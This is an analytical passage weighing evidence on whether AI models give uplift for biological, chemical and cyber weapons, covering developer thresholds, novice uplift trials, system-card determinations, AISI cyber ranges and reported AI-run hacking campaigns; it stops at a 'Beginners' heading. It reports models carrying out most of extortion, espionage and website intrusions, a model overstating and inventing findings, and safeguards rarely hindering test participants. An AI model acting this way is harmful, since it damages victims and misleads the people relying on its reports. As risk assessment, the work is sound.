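Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons describes the people involved in the most detail. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the model must be able to replace a specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

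OpenAI's cyber thresholds mostly concern automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work, which the High threshold could miss. The objection is fair, although the word "including" in OpenAI's definition leaves some room to count other ways of removing bottlenecks.

The companies' thresholds for harm also differ from the law's. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack that killed 100 people would fall well short of that, but it would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at 50 deaths.

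None of the definitions specifies how large an improvement must be to count as "meaningful", "significant" or "sufficient". Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead.

One way to define "meaningful uplift" more precisely would be to start from an acceptable level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of a particular harm. US aviation rules similarly limit the chance of certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide such questions alone, so the paper proposes using the limits to help set capability thresholds and relying mainly on those thresholds.

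### Finding a dangerous capability and failing to rule it out

A developer may add safeguards without having found that its model gives uplift. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it called ASL-3 protections, which included stronger security for the model's weights and measures against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution. The decision is evidence that the company took the possibility of uplift seriously, but not that people could do more harm with the model than without it.

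On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. As a precaution, it tightened security and paused internal work with the model that didn't meet the new requirements. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

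The September finding was about what Astra can do with the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. This is close to claiming that a model can do the whole task, but it doesn't measure how much better human attackers do with Astra than with other tools.

Whether a developer can rule out a capability depends on its tests as well as its model. If a model gets nearly every question right on an easy test, the developer learns only that it needs a harder test. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Ruling out weapons capabilities can become difficult in the same way.

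A developer has good reason to act before it has proof that a model is dangerous, since waiting could do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. But the decision to act is weaker as evidence that a compute threshold missed a dangerous model. Epoch's range for Claude Opus 4 extends below 10^26 FLOP. If the true figure is there, the American threshold missed a model that its developer chose to guard as if it might be dangerous. Showing that the model was dangerous would require evidence about what people can do with it.

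## Judging the evidence on biological and chemical weapons

Most of the public evidence about models and weapons of mass destruction concerns biology. The early trials found little effect, but in 2025 developers began adding stronger safeguards as a precaution. The results of two further trials, published in February 2026, seem to conflict. Novices with access to models did far better on biology problems at a computer, but they completed a sequence of laboratory tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

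### Early trials and the first precautions

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study in which the think tank RAND asked teams to play attackers. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, fifteen three-person teams each planned an attack in one of four scenarios. Every team could use the internet, and in each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. RAND concluded in January 2024 that the models of the day "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh thought RAND might be overstating its results, since the teams only wrote plans. The study was also too small, with two chatbot teams per scenario, to detect anything but a very large effect.

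OpenAI published its own trial the same month, comparing people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of participants' answers, which was too small to be conclusive.

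By 2025, newer models had overtaken most specialists on a difficult written test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements about it. An answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Random guessing would get about 6% of the four-statement questions right and almost none of the ten-statement ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading reasoning model beat 94% of the experts, even on questions in their own specialities.

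The VCT leaves out openly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, treats a model's VCT score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a wider set of tests before releasing it in May 2025. The tests, described in Anthropic's *System card* (2025), included question sets, expert reviews and trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues call the uplift in the planning trials notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants. Anthropic itself concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards.

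OpenAI took a similar step two months later. In June 2025 it still placed its reasoning model o3 below its High threshold for biology, according to BGR. In July it decided to treat ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and run programs for a user, as High. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product in that category. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. By then, neither company had published a trial large enough to show whether beginners could do more in a laboratory with a model than without one.

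### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran an earlier, small pilot study on this question at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they describe giving ten employees with no laboratory experience a harmless three-day exercise. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three people in the model group finished on their first attempt, compared with one in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four in the model group and either two or three in the internet group, for which the paper's figures are inconsistent. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The result is compatible with a large benefit from the model or with none, and Romero-Severson and colleagues present it mainly as a lesson in how to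 run such studies.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial fifteen times as large, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. The staff who scored the results did not know which group each sample came from.

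The participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that represented part of a virology workflow. They received goals but no instructions, had to work out which materials to use, and could try each task as often as they liked. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety classifiers switched off. Active Site blocked the internet group's access to AI tools. All participants had taken a four-hour course in using language models before being assigned to a group.

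Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is about right, the models could have lowered the success rate to about 1.6% or raised it to about 17%.

Active Site had expected far more successes. It planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. At the success rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Although the trial was good evidence against the very large effect its designers had in mind, it did little to rule out a doubling.

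The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In a cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance, and it came from a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided test. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

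To learn more from this partial evidence, they pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%. For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues conclude that uplift from mid-2025 models was probably modest and that the upper limit of 2.62 likely rules out anything larger. That is a fair reading for a single task, although they chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. The limit does not apply to a longer project, where gains at several steps can multiply. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders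 had no authority over the trial's design.

### A larger gain at the computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that need no laboratory. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience attempted longer tasks, usually one each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

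The headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). These figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the change in accuracy. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Starting from 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with models. That is still a big improvement, since even the lower end is more than double the starting figure.

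On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts averaged 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, models raised novices' scores from 10.4% to 41.3%, and experts averaged 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models or ask colleagues. Novices with models can get answers that used to require a virologist, but beating experts under these conditions does not make them virologists.

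Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Many participants evidently either failed to get the best available answers from the models or got them and then changed them.

Models did not help on one set of problems, a long virology design task. The group with models scored 53.4% and the group without scored 58.2%. Everyone had received the main published paper on the subject, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage in finding the right information. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left part of the instructions out of the human version and some models refused to answer.

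The study has other weaknesses. The written results depend on only ten people. Some participants in both groups had tested language models before, so they were novices in biology but not in using AI. A few participants found questions from two of the public tests online. These weaknesses could not easily explain a gap as wide as the one on the VCT, but the exact multiple may not hold for other people.

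Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards of the time hardly hindered misuse. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the participants were answering test questions and at least one of the tests leaves out openly hazardous material. Someone asking for help with an actual weapon might have met more resistance.

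### How both results can be true

Participants in both trials had access to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, among other models, so the difference between the two trials isn't due to one having better models.

Part of the difference between the two results is arithmetic. In the cell-growing task, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so even perfect success in the model group would have made the ratio only 1.8. On the VCT the internet group scored 5.1%, which left room for a twentyfold improvement. The 4.16 reported by Zhang and colleagues is also an odds ratio. Expressed the same way, the cell-growing result is about 1.8 instead of 1.25, which is still well below 4.16 but closer to it than the published figure.

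The length of the laboratory trial also matters. Participants had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so someone without a model could spend a day searching for information that a model would have supplied in a minute and still have weeks left to use it. This fits with the finding that the model group started tasks and moved through the early steps sooner but did not finish the whole sequence more often.

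A novice can also get full marks on a written test by copying down a correct answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the advice and notice when something has gone wrong. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone do a procedure may teach things that a written explanation doesn't.

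Novices also have trouble telling good advice from bad. In the laboratory trial, the models gave usable step-by-step guidance for some tasks, but for another they often recommended the wrong things. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but was no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have caught the mistakes. Over the eight weeks, the model group's confidence in the models fell, while people in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

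Better use of the models might have produced a larger effect. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. However, those who used the models more did not succeed more often at the cell-growing task, so encouraging more use may not be enough.

Neither trial isolates the effect of one model. Participants could switch between models from several developers, and some of those models may have used far more training compute than others. The trials show the combined benefit of the models available in mid-2025, so they can't tell us how much of it a person would have got from the smallest model alone.

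### Developers' determinations in 2026

Developers had stronger models by the second half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both judged that their leading models might help people with basic training make known weapons. They also judged that these models had not crossed the higher thresholds, which mainly concern new weapons. Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are the same model with different safeguards.

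| Model | Date | Developer | Judgement on biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic | Treated as able to help significantly with known weapons; below the threshold for new ones |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic | Limited uplift for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Anthropic | Same as Mythos 5 |
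| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic | Same as Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | Treated as High, not Critical |

Anthropic called its June judgement on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This is the most direct statement of danger in any of these determinations, but neither of the 2026 trials tested people with such resources.

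Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains in more detail how the company decides. Specialists used a version of the model with its refusals removed and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means it matches a world-leading expert. The median score from the biologists was 2, and no expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4. Reviewers found the model very good at planning, logistics and summarising research, but said it was too optimistic, seldom had new ideas and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch.

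In another exercise, five teams spent 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the model largely made up for the generalists' lack of expertise. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had it, so the exercise can't show how well the generalists would have done without it.

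*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's judgement on new weapons depends mostly on exercises like these. This is a weakness because only a handful of experts gave the ratings, and the company that wants to release the model decides how to interpret them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an update to the threshold for new weapons, so judgements from different months may not all use the same standard.

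OpenAI relies more on written tests to decide whether a model is High. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four. For three, the mark to beat is the score that only one in five experts exceeded. The fourth tests tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up through practice, and the mark to beat is the experts' most common answer. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also gives an upper estimate that counts every refusal as correct.

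| Test | Questions | Mark to beat | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts Astra as above the mark on three of the four tests. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra refused about 16 questions and would have had to get at least 11 of them right to pass the mark. OpenAI also thinks this test and the one on unpublished procedures may now be too easy to be informative, and it may retire both. The virology result is the clearest, because Astra scored well above the mark without any adjustment. Anthropic reports a similar score, 58%, for Mythos 5.1 on its own version of the VCT.

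These scores show that the models have a great deal of practical knowledge. OpenAI therefore treats Astra as High as a precaution, and says further laboratory trials might change its conclusion. It also ran four computer-based tests of biological design to check for Critical capability, and Astra did not reach the threshold on any of them.

Outside testers have seen the same rise in knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says this earlier OpenAI model scored higher than any previously tested model on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. The model also did well at computer-based tasks such as reproducing published biology software.

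The developers' safeguards have gone beyond what their stated thresholds would require. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for new weapons but still restricted its use for advanced biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In November the company kept the same arrangement for its next release. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Another LessWrong post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, argues that developers should publish intermediate levels so that outsiders can follow decisions like these.

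### Chemical weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological ones. The trials by Active Site, by Los Alamos, and by Scale AI with SecureBio all tested biology, as did the 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI. The developers' thresholds cover both kinds of weapon, but their tests mostly cover only biological ones.

OpenAI says it uses biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category because a biological attack could do more harm than a chemical one. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it leaves the chemical risk largely unmeasured. A model might be better or worse at chemistry than at virology, and a chemical attack requires different skills and equipment.

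Anthropic included chemists in its review of Mythos 5.1, and they disagreed sharply. Two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's. A third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. With so few raters, the disagreement could reflect the scenarios they chose, how they used the model or what they already knew. Mythos 5.1 also leads on most of Anthropic's life-science tests, including one on organic chemistry. This suggests models' general knowledge of chemistry is improving along with their other abilities, but it does not show how much more an attacker could achieve with the model's help.

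### Skill, materials and unrepresentative tests

Sceptics argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle. Romero-Severson and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, write that skill is often the primary barrier for someone untrained in biology. The Active Site trial partly supports the sceptics, since very few people in either group completed the core sequence, even with a well-stocked laboratory and eight weeks to practise.

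But the same trial also showed that beginners can learn some practical skills faster than specialists expect. The researchers had thought the cell-growing task would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a model. If videos and repeated attempts can replace some hands-on teaching, lack of skill is a weaker barrier than the sceptics suppose, although the models didn't contribute to this result. The sceptics' argument also applies only to beginners, because a trained biologist already has the skill. What a trained biologist may mainly lack is knowledge from a neighbouring field, which is one of the gaps that Anthropic's reviewers said Mythos 5.1 filled.

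The trials also leave out the difficulty of obtaining materials. Active Site supplied everything the participants in its trial needed, so success would have overstated what an attacker working alone could achieve. But leaving out the preparations could also hide some uplift, because Anthropic's reviewers thought planning and logistics were among the things the model did best. Governments and well-funded groups may already have laboratories. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

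Critics also say that the tests don't resemble an attack, which is true of the written tests, as the developers know. Anthropic intends to drop one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. But unrepresentative tests can also understate how dangerous models are. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their trial as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's ability to use them are improving. The models they tested were more than a year old when OpenAI released Astra.

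A large enough new trial with current models would answer some of these objections. Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate.

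## Judging the evidence on cyberattacks

Researchers can test a model's hacking ability more directly than its usefulness for biological weapons, because the model can attempt the attack itself. They can then easily check whether it got into the system. Criminals and state hackers have also used models in real attacks, and investigators have described some of these in detail.

In both the tests and the attacks, models have done much of the work themselves. There is far less evidence about how much they help beginners. None of the attacks described below came close to the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic.

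### Tests on practice systems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. In some of its tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden text, the flag. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

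AISI also uses tests of single skills to estimate each model's time horizon. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would nearly triple it in a year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon nearly six times as long in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

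A separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts, found that the length of tasks AI models can solve has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex could solve tasks that take an expert about three hours. That figure isn't comparable with AISI's 16 minutes, because Lyptus required success only half the time and tested newer models. But the two studies roughly agree on the rate of growth.

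The growth rate is better established than the latest models' exact horizons. AISI's 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. But AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so these tests can't show how much longer a task it could manage. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, so its results understate what models can do with more tokens.

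A real attack requires many skills in sequence, so AISI built two simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert around 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. In both, the model starts with network access and can use up to 100 million tokens.

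| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

On "The Last Ones", Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Over so many steps, small differences in reliability at each step lead to large differences in how often a model finishes. If the steps were independent, a model would need to pass each one about 96% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98% of the time to finish six in ten. In practice, some steps are much harder than others, and models tend to get stuck on those.

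Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Two models with the same underlying rate could easily complete three and six of their ten attempts. But a few successes are enough to show that a model can carry out the attack, and an attacker who fails can try again. At a 30% success rate, five attempts would produce at least one success 83% of the time. Repeated attempts can also be inexpensive. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85.

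On a real network, though, each failed attempt could alert the defenders. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and didn't penalise models for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but does not conclude that it could defeat a well-defended one. The results are good evidence that a model can carry out most of an attack, at least against easy targets.

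### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous, it first gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and separates two abilities an attacker needs. One is finding a flaw in software. The other is exploit development, which means working out how to use a known flaw to make the software do something its owner doesn't want.

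The sceptics seem to have been wrong about exploit development. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of test results, most of which measure this ability, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but Epoch also found good reasons why earlier comparisons had made the two models look alike. Some used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

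The lack of a catastrophe in the weeks after GPT-5.5's release is also weaker evidence for the sceptics' view than it seems. It could mean that the model isn't very dangerous, but it could also mean that the safeguards worked or that attackers had not yet learned to use the model.

Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was a smaller step. In complete simulated attacks developed by the security company Irregular, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. These leading models still failed to finish the attacks in most runs.

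### The developers' decisions

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber capability in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, without definitive proof that the model met the threshold, as it had with ChatGPT Agent for biology the year before. At that point no model had completed either of AISI's ranges, so AISI's April results are better evidence of what models could do.

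By June, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow tasks but did worse on the ranges.

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. It restricted Mythos Preview after looking at what the model could do and judging that defenders needed time to prepare. This approach lets a developer react to something it didn't anticipate when setting its thresholds, but outsiders have no stated standard to hold it to.

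The most serious determination so far is OpenAI's finding in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra met the company's Critical threshold, which goes well beyond what AISI's undefended ranges can test. OpenAI was judging its own model, but if it is right, Astra can do far more by itself than Mythos Preview showed in AISI's published tests.

### Two campaigns that Anthropic disclosed

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal chose to run the campaign and directed it, while Claude did much of the work of breaking into the networks, helped decide which data to take and wrote the demands.

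Anthropic thought the model had let one person do the work of a team. The case is therefore mainly evidence that models can help someone attack more victims in less time. It is weaker evidence that they can help a beginner, because we don't know how skilled the criminal was or how many organisations they could have broken into without Claude. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000 each, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of SB 53's $1 billion figure. Disruption and repairs could add a lot to that, but probably not enough to reach $1 billion.

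The second campaign was espionage. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in November, calling it the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI (Fortune, 2025). The company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and Claude Code did 80–90% of the work. The attackers got into only a small number of the targets (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025).

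Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that people chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. It also says that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, so the attackers had to check its results.

Some security researchers doubted the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details outsiders needed to check its account or look for the same intruders in their own networks. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, although the story was awkward for the company because its own product had done the hacking.

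The 80–90% figure measures how much of the activity the model carried out, not how much it contributed to the campaign's success. If an agent takes a thousand small actions during a campaign and a person makes five decisions, the agent has done more than 99% of the work by that count, but the campaign might have failed without those five decisions. A state hacking group could probably have done the model's share itself, given more time and staff. If Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, the campaign is strong evidence that a model can save skilled attackers a great deal of labour, but it doesn't show that the model could have planned and run the operation alone.

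### Attacks in 2026

A campaign in the autumn of 2026 comes closer to showing a model working alone, and outsiders could check more of the evidence. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found that several hackers had accidentally left their AI systems visible on the internet, and he watched them work. The most active hacker, a Chinese speaker, began using AI agents on 25 September to break into the websites of online retailers and other companies in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies.

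The hacker's instructions outlined the tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents did almost everything else, and a successful break-in typically took them around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated the total cost at about $5,000, which is $50 per successful break-in, or about $4 per site if failed attempts are included.

Reuters reviewed the hacker's records itself, identified the victims and contacted them. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken action after the incident, and the appliance company SharkNinja confirmed a break-in. Two smaller businesses also said someone had broken into their systems. This evidence is stronger than in the espionage case because it doesn't depend on the developer's word. It also makes Anthropic's earlier account easier to believe, since someone outside the company has now watched agents do similar work.

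Nobody has shown that the damage was serious. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took. Deere had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. The agents also failed at more than nine in ten sites. The case supports the claim that a model can carry out a complete attack on an ordinary company website with very little direction. Attacking a hospital network or a power grid would be much harder.

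It is less clear what the case shows about the hacker. The hacker could say which tactics they preferred, so they probably knew something about hacking. Criminals had automated tools for attacking many websites long before language models existed, so some of the sites might have been breached without AI. But Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly thirty years, was impressed by how the agents got into one large company after their first approaches failed. He said it was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond a beginner using other people's ready-made tools.

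The agents used both Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. As in the biology trials, where participants could switch between models, we can't tell how much each model contributed. DeepSeek's models might have done most of the work, or the hacker might have needed Claude for the difficult parts.

The same Reuters report describes other cases from 2026. In August, the Israeli firm Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used an AI coding tool to break into seven organisations. In September, it documented attacks in which AI agents helped criminals break into 25 companies and steal the details of at least 600,000 credit cards. In October, a hacker used an autonomous model to attack OpenCode, an AI coding platform. The company's founder said the attack ran non-stop for 48 hours (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber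 attacks*). The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of users, and some people lost as much as $1,700.

Small attacks could add up to a large total if they stay this cheap. If each victim lost $50,000, which is only an assumption, 20,000 successful attacks would cause $1 billion in damage. At $50 each, those attacks would cost $1 million, a small sum for an organised criminal group. However, easy targets would become scarcer as victims improved their defences.

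### What the count of incidents can show

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) tries to list every published case. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 from 2023 onward, including deepfake fraud as well as break-ins. It judged that AI had done some of the attack work itself, instead of only assisting a person, in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%).

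The increase is probably real, given how much better models did on AISI's tests over the same period, but its size is uncertain. The site counts only cases that people noticed and published. Security companies have been looking harder for AI in attacks, and a break-in by an autonomous agent is more newsworthy than one where the attacker used a chatbot to correct an email. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. About half of the cases (146) are graded as confirmed, meaning that the developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator had evidence that the attacker used AI and said so.

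The biggest gap in the evidence for judging compute thresholds is that the model is unnamed in 170 of the 289 cases, so nobody can check whether it was above or below a threshold.

Companies that help hacking victims have also seen demand rise sharply. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that one of them, the Israeli company Sygnia, reached full capacity on 29 October after several clients called for help at once. People in the industry named the month "Black October" and linked the attacks to automated AI tools. This demand is good evidence that there were more attacks than these companies could handle, but poor evidence of how many would have happened without AI.

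### Beginners

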